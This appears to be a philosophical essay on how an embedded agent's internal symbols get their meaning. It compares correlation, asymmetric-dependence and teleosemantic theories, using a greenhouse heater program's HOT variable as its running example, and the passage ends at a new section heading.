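# How an embedded agent's symbols get their meaning through its interface, and when its sensors can be trusted

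## Why is it hard to say what an agent's symbols mean?

An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog, a robot or a trading program. Many agents have internal states that appear to stand for things outside them, such as a memory of a past event or a program variable for temperature. A symbol, in the broad sense, is any internal state or variable that an agent's other processes use. Its content is what it is about, and so what would make it true or false. Grounding is whatever ties a symbol to its content without an outside interpreter supplying the meaning. For artificial agents, this tie has to run through an interface, made up of the sensors, the actuators and any machinery between them and the agent. Asking what a symbol means therefore soon raises the more practical question of when the readings from the interface can be trusted.

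For example, a program might control the heater in a greenhouse. A thermometer hangs among the plants and sends its reading to a network gateway. The gateway sends the program a 1 if the reading is above 25 °C and a 0 otherwise, and the program stores the digit in a variable, HOT. The program then sends a command back through the same gateway to switch the heater on if HOT is 0 or off if HOT is 1.

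When HOT has the value 1, it could reasonably mean that the air is hot, that the thermometer reads high, or that the gateway sent a 1. Only a fault can make one of these true and another false.

| Situation (HOT is 1 in every row) | The air is hot | The thermometer reads high | The gateway sent a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm afternoon, everything working | true | true | true |
| Cold air, sun shining straight on the thermometer | false | true | true |
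| Cold air, low reading, gateway stuck at 1 | false | false | true |

In both faulty situations the heater stays off and the plants get cold. Someone who takes HOT to be about the air will say the program is wrong about the world, while someone who takes it to be about the gateway will say the variable is correct, because the gateway did send a 1. The code runs identically in all three rows, so reading it won't show who is right. The variable's name won't either, since renaming it X17 would leave every command to the heater unchanged.

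### Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He was challenging the view that a mind is a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine and recombine physical tokens based only on their shape. For Harnad, a token counts as a symbol only within a whole system of such rules and tokens. A thermostat that turns on the furnace below 70 degrees acts in accordance with a rule, but it contains no explicit statement of the rule. HOT alone would not qualify as a symbol either, but we can still ask whose interpretation makes it mean anything.

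Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would find that every entry leads only to more Chinese (the one for "zebra" leads to "horse" and "stripes"). This is difficult, but codebreakers do something similar with ancient languages by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language. A purely symbolic program is in that learner's position, and adding all of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help.

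Harnad reports that philosophers such as Jerry Fodor typically reply that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". He objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and the greenhouse example supports his objection. Unlike the dictionary learner's symbols, HOT has a causal connection to the world. But that connection runs from the air through the thermometer and the gateway, so HOT is equally well connected to all three candidates, and nothing yet determines which one it means. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), which restates Harnad's problem, locates it at this same point, the interface between agent and environment.

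Harnad took one of his two illustrations from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching Chinese characters to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

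Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that some of the characters the man receives could come from the camera, and some of his replies could drive the motors, but he would know neither fact and would still only be shuffling characters. If he ran the greenhouse program, he would receive slips marked 1 or 0 and return slips marked ON or OFF without ever learning that there is a greenhouse. Other critics attribute the understanding to the whole system, of which the man is one part. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules, work outdoors and understand no more than before. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees with the critics that the man's failure to understand does not prove that the system fails to understand. He thinks the argument still leaves us to explain how a system can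 understand when its central symbol manipulator does not.

As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad criticizes only symbolic programs and is hopeful about a solution. Searle also denies that devices like the one in the greenhouse have beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle responds that any theory with this consequence is false, though he admits he is asserting this without argument.

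It seems possible to ask what HOT is about without settling that dispute. Müller separates the easy problem of explaining and reproducing the function of meaning in artificial agents from the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. Deciding which of three conditions would make HOT true seems to be part of the easy problem, though it is still fairly difficult.

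### The ban on smuggled meaning

If the programmer's label does not ground HOT, other kinds of help from the programmer may be suspect too. In 2005 Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, drew up a general rule, the zero semantic commitment condition. It has two prohibitions and a permission:

- No innatism: the agent may not start with meanings already installed.
- No externalism: nobody who already has command of meanings may upload them from outside.
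- The agent may use its own capacities, such as computation, perception and movement, provided that these are not already semantic.

Taddeo and Floridi held eight published strategies to this standard and concluded that none met it, including Harnad's. Harnad proposed to ground elementary names in the senses. His agent forms analogue copies of its sensor input, picks out the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and attaches a name to the result. "Zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, then gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". A neural network could learn to find the features, but Taddeo and Floridi object that the network's categories still depend on people. If a trainer selects the examples and gives feedback, the trainer has supplied the meaning. If the network learns without labels, somebody still built in its biases and feature detectors, and somebody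 has to check whether the groupings make sense. By this reasoning the greenhouse program also fails, because whoever chose its 25 °C threshold already knew what counts as hot for the plants.

Two years later, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi offered a solution that they think passes. When their imagined robot turns left, it enters an internal state that corresponds to turning left. A second machine inside the robot takes these states as data and attaches symbols to them, so a symbol's first meaning is the internal state that the action produced, regardless of the action's purpose.

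Müller replies that the proposal fails because it leaves out purpose. A symbol has meaning only if it can be used rightly or wrongly, and without goals nothing the robot does is a success or a failure. Either the robot has goals, which it must have got from somewhere, or it merely interacts with its surroundings as a sunflower does. In 2008 the roboticist Luc Steels declared the grounding problem solved by robots that build up networks of meanings through interaction. Müller objects on similar grounds that the programmers of those robots had decided what would count as successful communication.

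Müller's objection seems right, and it applies to animals as well as robots. Animals inherit much of their equipment, so a rule against every innate resource would leave us unable to explain how any species came to use meaningful signals. The condition is more useful for examining how much of the meaning of HOT the designer put in, on any given account, than for accepting or rejecting the account. Theories of content differ a good deal over whether a designer's contribution is a cheat or part of the explanation.

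### What crosses the interface

The three candidates can be stated exactly using notation adapted from *Agents and Environments*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* on artint.info. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

- The percept pₜ is the data that the interface delivers to the agent at step t. In the greenhouse it is 0 or 1.
- The action aₜ is the command that the agent issues at step t, ON or OFF.
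- The history hₜ = (p₀, a₀, p₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, pₜ) is everything that has crossed the interface by the time the agent chooses aₜ.
- A policy π assigns a command to every history, so that aₜ = π(hₜ). The greenhouse policy uses only the latest percept: OFF if pₜ = 1, ON if pₜ = 0.

Agents do not usually store their whole history. They keep a memory state mₜ, update it by a fixed rule, mₜ₊₁ = remember(mₜ, pₜ), and choose aₜ = command(mₜ, pₜ). Symbols are features of this internal processing.

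Now let wₜ be the state of the world at step t, T(wₜ) the air temperature, M(wₜ) the thermometer's reading, and G the gateway's conversion of a reading into a digit. With the gateway in order, pₜ = G(M(wₜ)). A stuck gateway amounts to replacing G with the constant 1. The candidates for what HOT means are then three conditions:

- the air is hot: T(wₜ) > 25
- the thermometer reads high: M(wₜ) > 25
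- the gateway sent a 1: pₜ = 1

The policy takes only percepts and past commands as input. If the thermometer stops matching the air temperature but this history is unchanged, the program's commands cannot reflect the difference.

Something similar holds on the way out. In the textbook's example, a household agent orders 12 rolls of toilet paper at $2.10 and may not get them, because the store has run out or the price has moved. The greenhouse program can issue ON to a heater that somebody has unplugged. A gateway might also block commands or translate them into something else, in which case it acts as a controller, a component that stands between the agent and the world and can alter what the agent does. (The textbook uses "controller" differently, for the part of the agent that chooses the commands.)

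### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The notation separates the agent from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the gamepad, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and their formal example is AIXI, an idealised learner. Such agents are also commonly called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

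Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It can reason about and modify itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

The greenhouse program is in Emmy's situation. If it runs on a computer among the plants, the computer's heat reaches the thermometer, and damp can corrupt the memory that holds HOT. If the heater and the gateway share an electrical circuit, switching on the heater can interrupt the readings. It is also unclear where the program's interface begins, whereas Alexei's is clearly his screen and gamepad. An engineer could count the gateway as part of the agent, so that "the gateway sent a 1" describes an event inside the agent, or as part of the world, so that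 it describes an external event.

*Embedded and Simulated Agents*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, distinguishes agents by what supplies their percepts. An embedded agent runs in the real world, while a simulated agent runs against a simulator, a program that takes in the agent's commands and returns appropriate percepts. Engineers use simulators to debug an agent before deployment, or when the real environment is dangerous or the body is expensive to build, but the results are only as good as the simulator's model. Demski and Garrabrant use "embedded" differently, for any agent that is physically part of the world, which includes a program being tested against a simulator on a laptop.

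Suppose the programmer tests the greenhouse program against a simple model of sun, glass and heater. The policy is the same as it will be after installation, and the history could be the same too, digit for digit. But during the test, the digits come from a simulator rather than a thermometer in greenhouse air. HOT might mean what it will mean after installation and be false for now, or it might be about a number inside the simulator, or about nothing. We can't tell which from the history, because it could be the same in both settings.

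### Content, accuracy and entitlement

Three questions about a symbol like HOT are easily confused: what it is about, whether it is accurate, and whether anyone is entitled to rely on the interface that sets it. The roboticist Deb Roy separates them in a footnote to *Semiotic Schemas* (2005). He says that a robot's belief in x is true exactly when x is the case, and that he, as the designer, can verify this match from outside. He calls this "designer semantics", a term he takes from the theorist Mark Bickhard. He adds that for a true belief to count as knowledge, the robot must in some sense be able to justify it.

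Whether a symbol is accurate depends on what it is about. When the sun shines on the thermometer in cold air, HOT is false if it is about the air and true if it is about the thermometer, and no further measurement will settle which it is about. Whether anyone is entitled to rely on HOT is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose HOT is about the air, and the thermometer jams at 31 °C on a day when the air happens to be at 31 °C. HOT is then true by luck, and nobody who knew of the jam would rely on it. Conversely, a well-maintained thermometer can mislead on one freak morning, even though the gardener had every reason to trust it.

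The gardener is better placed than the program to find such reasons. The gardener can bring in a second thermometer, or trace the cable and find that the gateway is stuck. The program receives one digit at a time from one gateway, and any message that the gateway works would have to come through that same gateway.

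## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another?

A theory of content should settle whether HOT is about the air, the thermometer reading or the gateway's digit, or explain why there is no single answer. It can't rely on anyone's interpretation of HOT, because that would raise Harnad's problem again. Most of the theories below therefore use only facts that natural science could study, such as causes, probabilities and biological functions.

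### Correlation

The most popular starting point has been physical correlation, according to Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* (2006). The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out an influential version in 1981, based on the idea that one event can indicate another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a later form of his definition. An event R indicates a condition C if

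- C is in fact the case, and
- the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions, the "channel conditions", hold.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes Dretske's example of a doorbell. A ring indicates a visitor if the bells in his neighbourhood ring only when somebody presses them. It would no longer do so if people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them.

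Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, asks for less than certainty. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018) he offers what he calls a "derisively simple" solution to the grounding problem. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E. He suggests mutual information as one way to measure this. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another:

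I(x; X) = H(x) − H(x | X)

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about x, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know X. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose the air is hot half the time, the thermometer is right 90% of the time whether the air is hot or cold, and HOT copies the reading exactly.

- Before we look at HOT, our uncertainty about the air is 1 bit.
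- After we look, there is a 90% chance that the air matches HOT. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.
- HOT therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the air.
- The reading is also high half the time, and HOT leaves no doubt about it. HOT therefore carries 1 bit about the reading.

If HOT is about whatever it correlates with best, it is about the reading rather than the air. Once the gateway becomes unreliable, however, HOT correlates better with something other than the reading. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the gateway sends the wrong digit 1 time in 20.

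| Information that HOT carries about | Perfect gateway | Gateway wrong 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| the air | 0.53 bits | 0.42 bits |
| the thermometer reading | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| the gateway's digit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This pattern holds whatever the numbers are. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, applies to any chain in which each link depends only on the one before it. The last link in such a chain can't carry more information about a distant link than about a nearer one. So if a state is about whatever it correlates with most strongly, it can never be about the air rather than the digit, however good the thermometer is.

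Dretske's stricter standard gives a similar result. When HOT is 1, the probability that the air is hot is only 0.9, so HOT does not indicate hot air. If we add channel conditions, such as the thermometer being in the shade and working properly, the probability rises to 1. But HOT still indicates the high reading too, so the standard doesn't settle which of the two HOT is about. It's also hard to see why shade should be a channel condition unless we have already decided that HOT is about the air.

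Armstrong accepts much of this. A neural network trained only on black cats and white dogs ends up with an output that predicts "black" and "cat" equally well. He thinks it is pointless to ask which one the output stands for within that set of pictures, since the two words are synonyms there. Only a white cat or a black dog could separate them. A thermostat in a laboratory has an internal variable that tracks both the temperature and the current in the wire from its thermometer. In ordinary conditions, the sun may fall on the thermometer or somebody may swap the wire, and then the variable tracks only the current. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person who badly wants to report the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, so human estimates stay close to the temperature across more environments, though a clever enough adversary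 could still fool the person. He thinks the basis for Searle's denial that thermostats have beliefs about temperature is just the variable's poor correlation with temperature outside a narrow range of conditions.

A later post, *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020), replaces the question of whether an agent's symbols are well grounded with the question of what they are grounded as, and in which contexts. That is a good question for a gardener who wants to know when to rely on HOT. But in any setting where the air, the reading and the digit vary together, it allows HOT to be a symbol for all three, so it doesn't settle which of them would make HOT false when they disagree.

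### The distance problem and the disjunction problem

The greenhouse numbers illustrate two separate difficulties for theories of this kind. One is the distance problem, explaining why a state is about a distant object rather than a nearer link in the chain from the object to the state. When you see a chair across the room, you represent a solid object that you could walk over to and sit on, not a stream of light or a pattern of firing in your retina. Yet your visual state correlates at least as well with the light and the firing as with the chair.

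The other is the disjunction problem, which Fodor named. It is easiest to see in a crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you mistake some crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. The paper has caused your CAT state, so on this theory CAT is about cats or crumpled paper, and your state was correct because crumpled paper was there. Every would-be mistake widens the content in this way, so no mistake is possible. The problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat, talk of dogs has caused CAT too.

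HOT has the same problem. With a perfect gateway, HOT carries 0.53 bits about the air but a full bit about the condition "the air is hot and the thermometer is right, or the air is cold and the thermometer is wrong". If we choose content by correlation, we should prefer this disjunction, and then HOT can never be false.

A natural repair is to let a state's content be fixed by what causes it in good conditions, when only the right cause can produce it. In those conditions cats cause CAT and paper doesn't. The repair requires defining good conditions without already knowing what the state is about. A gateway stuck at 1 is a bad condition if HOT is about the air, but not if HOT is about the gateway's digit. The repair also doesn't solve the distance problem, since in good conditions the thermometer reads high whenever the air is hot.

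Fodor's own solution, from 1990, is known as asymmetric dependence. Applied to the cat, it has three parts:

1. Cats cause CAT.
2. Other things, such as crumpled paper, sometimes cause CAT too.
3. The power of paper to cause CAT depends on the power of cats to do so, and not the other way round. If cats didn't cause CAT, paper wouldn't either. If paper stopped causing CAT, cats still would.

This is an attractive account of error. You mistake paper for a cat only because you have a way of recognising cats, and you could learn to stop being fooled by paper and still recognise cats. The theory doesn't rely on history or a prior list of good conditions.

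The main objection to asymmetric dependence is that it does rely on such a list, though less openly. Cats don't cause CAT in someone who is blind or unconscious, so Fodor restricts his causal laws to an "intact" perceiver and thinker. As the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, an intact perceiver is presumably one whose perceptual and cognitive systems are functioning properly, so the theory seems to need an account of proper functioning. If that account appeals to what the systems evolved to do, asymmetric dependence becomes a version of the theories Fodor meant it to replace.

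It also implies, oddly, that HOT in the greenhouse is about the gateway's digit rather than the air. If a 1 from the gateway no longer set HOT, hot air would no longer set it either. But if someone insulated the thermometer so that hot air no longer affected it, a 1 from the gateway would still set HOT. The air's influence therefore depends on the digit's, and not the other way round. Hot air can set HOT only through the digit, but an animal that can recognise cats by sight, sound and smell has no single nearby cause on which all the others depend, so it may escape this result.

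### What the state is for

We normally call a stuck gateway faulty because it isn't doing what it is there to do. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau introduced in 1984, uses this idea to explain content. On these theories, what a state is about depends on its function, or the functions of the systems that produce and use it.

Most of these philosophers define an item's function by its history. The function is, roughly, whatever earlier items of the same type did that led natural selection to favour the type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only pumping is a function of the heart. A damaged heart keeps this function even when it can no longer pump. Similarly, an internal state can have a content even when it misrepresents the world. Other selection processes, such as learning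 by trial and error, can also give things functions.

A designer can give an artefact a function too, but that function depends on the designer's intentions, which already have content. HOT therefore has at best derived content, which Taddeo and Floridi would reject as supplied from outside. A teleosemanticist can reply that the programmer's contribution is part of the explanation, as long as selection and learning can explain the programmer's own thoughts without appealing to another interpreter.

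Dretske adopted a theory of this type, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but then found a difficulty with it. Certain ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that respond to magnetic north and so guide them down into oxygen-poor sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, they seem to misrepresent in this case. But we could equally well say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and then they have worked correctly. Selection favoured both functions, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

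Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature can determinately represent a distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. If the creature can keep adding new ways indefinitely, its state can't be about any fixed list of nearby signals. Giving the greenhouse program a second thermometer wouldn't be enough, since HOT could still be about "one thermometer or the other reads high". The program would have to be able to learn new ways of detecting the temperature without limit. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every real creature ends up with a finite list. The requirement also seems to imply that innate perception can't represent distant things, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

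### Millikan's producers and consumers

A pure correlation theory leaves out how the agent uses the state. Armstrong describes an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer could treat "fear plus disgust" as a symbol for cold and correctly predict the temperature from it, even if no process inside the agent combines the two feelings or responds to the cold. The observer's success is therefore weak evidence about what the state does for the agent.

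Millikan's theory centres on how representations are used. On her theory, a representation is always a message between a producer and one or more consumers, and selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumers to work together. In her example, one beaver (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, and the others (the consumers) dive for cover. The signal includes the time and place of the splash, and it corresponds to danger at that time and place.

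Inside a single animal, the producer and consumer are parts of the body. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and the prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. To find the content of the signal, Millikan's theory has us take three steps:

1. Identify the consumer's function. The prey-catching system spread through the frog population because it fed frogs, so its function is to provide food.
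2. Look at the past occasions on which such systems did feed frogs and so helped to preserve the type.
3. Ask which correspondence between the signal and the world explains those successes. The frogs got fed when there was food at the place where they snapped.

The signal therefore means that there is frog food here now. This deals with both problems. A frog can't live on reflected light or on the image on its retina, so the signal is about the food rather than the light or the image. The signal can also be false, even most of the time, because it only had to match the presence of food often enough to be worth having, so Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is no longer needed.

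Critics think the theory makes contents too specific. A fly with an infection wouldn't have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow beside it. So the theory may imply that the signal means "food that is free of infection, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of signalling this only if its inputs carried information about infections and crows, which they don't. The reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on the signal's producer, and interpreters disagree over whether her original theory allowed for that.

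Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is harder to dismiss. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things trigger and that they enjoy. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are fewer snorf in this direction, and no kimu represents red. Pietroski points out that a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and that it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result. She thinks we should distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could never represent food as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

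### Neander's causal version and the dispute over the frog

Karen Neander starts from the producer. She holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things, and that to respond to a thing is to be caused by it to do something else. A sensory state R is about C, and not about some nearer cause that we can call Prox-C, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
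2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to Prox-C, this was because responding to Prox-C was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The second condition addresses the distance problem. The eye responds to reflected light as a way of responding to the object that reflects it, but not the reverse. Some critics question whether this condition fits the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

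The first condition separates Neander's theory from Millikan's. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. It responds to things that are small, dark and moving, and on her theory that is what the signal is about. Likewise, the kimu's B-state is about red. Other philosophers have proposed further contents for the frog's signal, and these proposals differ on whether the frog is making a mistake when, for example, somebody flicks a small dark pellet past it or an edible beetle crawls by.

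| Proposed content | Supporter | Pellet | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog food | Millikan | false | true |
| something small, dark and moving | Neander | true | true |
| small, dark, moving frog food | Nicholas Agar | false | true |
| roughly, a fly | Manolo Martínez, Marc Artiga | false | false |

Fodor took this disagreement as a reason to reject teleosemantics. If all the small dark moving things around the frog were flies, he argued, it would be equally correct to call its visual system a fly detector or a detector of small dark moving things. Content would then depend on which description we chose. The usual reply is that selection works through causes, so two properties can always occur together while only one of them explains why a trait spread. This works for the heart, which makes a thumping sound but was selected because it pumps blood. It doesn't quite settle the case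 of the frog, since ancestral frogs succeeded both because small, dark prey triggered their tongues and because that prey was nutritious.

Neander supports her choice with mainstream theories of vision, which hold that a visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties. Carolyn Price argues that contents like Millikan's make better sense of behaviour, since avoiding a predator is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. They may both be right for their own purposes, in which case the frog's signal has no single content independent of what we want to explain. Karl Bergman accepts this sort of indeterminacy for frogs, but he compares it to vagueness and argues that it doesn't spread to human beliefs. His view seems reasonable to me given the frog evidence, but it doesn't provide the single answer that a theory of content was supposed to supply.

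Two other versions bear on simple devices. Papineau's starts from desires. A desire is about the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is about the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. But success always needs more than one true belief. For example, switching off the heater on a hot day helps the plants only if the switch works, and the program has no state about the switch.

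Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory requires a system to produce its outcomes robustly, which includes producing them in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but one that also responds to light does. Shea allows functions to come from design, but the greenhouse program responds to a single digit, so it seems to fail his test. Tyler Burge thinks most teleosemantic theories are far too generous, because they attribute representations to bacteria and plants, where he sees nothing for representations to explain.

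### Demski's version

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, keeps the core of teleosemantics but drops its reliance on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* he holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. The optimiser could be natural selection, a person, or a training algorithm. We can trace a language model back through its training algorithm, and the people who wrote that algorithm, to human evolution, but Demski sees no need to build that ancestry into the theory.

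His version explains why a map is about its territory but the territory isn't about the map. Correlation can't explain this, because mutual information is the same in both directions (I(x; X) = I(X; x)). The greenhouse air carries 0.53 bits about HOT, just as HOT carries 0.53 bits about the air. The difference is which side somebody adjusts to fit the other. A cartographer who finds a mismatch corrects the map, not the territory. Similarly, the programmer chose the thermometer, the gateway and the code so that HOT would fit the air.

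The greenhouse complicates this a little, because the heater changes the air temperature. But it does so to reach the 25 °C target, and nobody designed it to make HOT true. So HOT resembles a belief, which ought to fit the world, and the target resembles a desire, which the world ought to be changed to fit.

Lies are a problem for the theory. If Demski tells you that the sun is green today, he hasn't optimised his sentence to reflect the colour of the sun, but the sentence still means that the sun is green. Demski answers that society as a whole keeps words meaningful through norms against lying and misusing words. If he says "wire" when he means a hose, someone will correct him. He means a hose even though "wire" does not mean hose, because there are two optimisation processes, his and the community's, and the community's is more powerful.

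He also considers defining meaning by the effect a speaker is trying to have on a listener's mind. But then we would need to explain the meaning of the listener's thoughts by what those thoughts are meant to communicate, perhaps to the listener's future self, and so on without end.

The appeal to society explains ordinary lies well, but it makes meaning depend on which process is stronger. If a saboteur sets the gateway to send a 1 on cold nights, the 1 still means "hot" as long as the gardener's efforts to keep it accurate outweigh the saboteur's efforts to falsify it. If the saboteur kept control of the gateway for years, it isn't clear when the 1 would stop being a false signal and take on a new meaning.

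*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) includes an observer in its account of meaning. An observer endorses a process if they would be willing to adopt its conclusions as their own if they knew them, and they perceive meaning where they endorse a conclusion for its accuracy. This describes how a gardener comes to treat HOT as meaningful, but leaves open whether HOT would mean anything if no one were there to endorse it.

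### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment challenges any theory that makes content depend on history. By chance, particles in a swamp form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, who talks as he does and whom his friends can't tell apart from him. But Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on a historical account of function, none of his parts has a function and none of his brain states is about anything. Many people find this very hard to believe.

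The intuition may be partly mistaken. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we credit Swampman with beliefs. And even philosophers with no interest in teleosemantics often hold, following Hilary Putnam, that physical duplicates can refer to different things.

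Demski thinks the case depends on which of two senses of "optimised" we use. A thing is optimised in the historical sense if an optimiser actually shaped it. It is optimised in the structural sense if it is built as if for a purpose, so that we can predict many of its features by assuming that purpose. Both senses have drawbacks.

- On the historical sense, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. Demski softens this by suggesting that the brain is itself an optimiser. As Swampman looks around and corrects his first impressions, his thoughts would soon acquire meaning. There is also a threat of a regress, if every purpose has to come from an earlier one.
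- On the structural sense, Swampman's thoughts have meaning from the start and no regress arises. But atoms of gas move through so many arrangements across the universe that some of them will at some moment spell out "1+1=2", and Demski accepts that this accidental pattern would then mean something.

He treats the choice between them as open, and says that his arguments are too loose for firm conclusions.

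Papineau offers a different defence in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He used to think it enough to say that a good theory may overrule our intuitions. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople, given that they have no plans or projects. Papineau agreed that it would clearly be wrong.

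Papineau's revised answer separates the role that beliefs play in our lives from whatever fills that role. Water fills the role of the clear, drinkable liquid around us, and chemists have found that in the actual world this liquid is H₂O. Someone dying of thirst on an imaginary planet would be glad of a different liquid that filled the same role, but that is no evidence that water isn't H₂O. Similarly, according to teleosemantics, states with a history of selection fill the role of beliefs in the actual world. We would care about Swampman because his states fill the same role, which is compatible with the theory. Papineau concedes that the actual existence of many Swamppeople would refute it.

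This defence works only if the counterexamples are imaginary. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, offers a similar argument meant to work without a fictitious creature. Schulte argues instead that if even a merely possible Swampman could have beliefs, then having beliefs can't consist in having a history of selection. Papineau's reply protects a claim about what beliefs are made of in our world, but it is less help in explaining what aboutness is.

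In the discussion below Demski's post, James Diacoumis appears to defend a third option. He keeps Millikan's producers and consumers but defines them by the causal roles they play now, regardless of their past. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, since Swampman has both producers and consumers, so his thoughts have content, while the gas that spells "1+1=2" has no producer and therefore no content. He admits that the view moves towards making content depend only on what is inside the agent, and that without history there may be many possible consumers and no way to choose between them.

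If a part's function is just what it is currently disposed to do, a part also can't be in error by failing to perform its function. A gateway stuck at 1 isn't disposed to report the reading, so reporting it would no longer be the gateway's function, and the constant 1 would no longer be a malfunction. Some philosophers have tried to define functions by a part's contribution to survival or other goals, without requiring a history of selection. Such definitions might make error possible again, but critics dispute whether they succeed.

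### What each theory makes of HOT

The table applies the theories to the two faulty greenhouse situations. In both, the air is cold but HOT is 1. Millikan and Neander designed their theories mainly for living things, so we treat the programmer's choices as if they were selection.

| Theory | What HOT is about | Sun on the thermometer | Gateway stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's indication, with no channel conditions | the gateway's digit | true | true |
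| Armstrong's prediction | whatever HOT predicts well in the chosen environments | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | the gateway's digit | true | true |
| Millikan's consumers | the plants needing no heat | false | false |
| Neander's responses | air above 25 °C | false | false |
| Demski, historical sense | air above 25 °C | false | false |
| Demski, structural sense | probably air above 25 °C | false | false |
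| Present causal role | probably air above 25 °C | false | unclear |

Millikan and Neander disagree here much as they do about the frog. The heater exists to keep the plants healthy, but the thermometer responds only to air temperature. Suppose the gardener replaced the tomatoes with alpines that do best at 10 °C. On a 20 °C day, a 0 would be false on Millikan's theory, because the plants need no heat, but true on Neander's, because the air is below 25 °C.

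The historical answer seems the most convincing for a device like this one. It implies that HOT is wrong in both faulty situations, as the gardener would say. Swampman is little problem for it, since every greenhouse controller in practical use was built by someone for a purpose. But on this answer, what HOT is about depends on facts the program has no access to. Suppose a technician installs the same code on a workbench to test gateways, with a lamp in place of the heater, and uses HOT only to show whether the gateway has sent a 1. There HOT is about the digit, and it is true when the gateway sticks at 1. As in the simulator test, the digits and commands could be the same on the workbench as in the greenhouse, so the program could not use them to determine what HOT was about.

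## What do symbols refer to when the only link to the world is text or a simulation?

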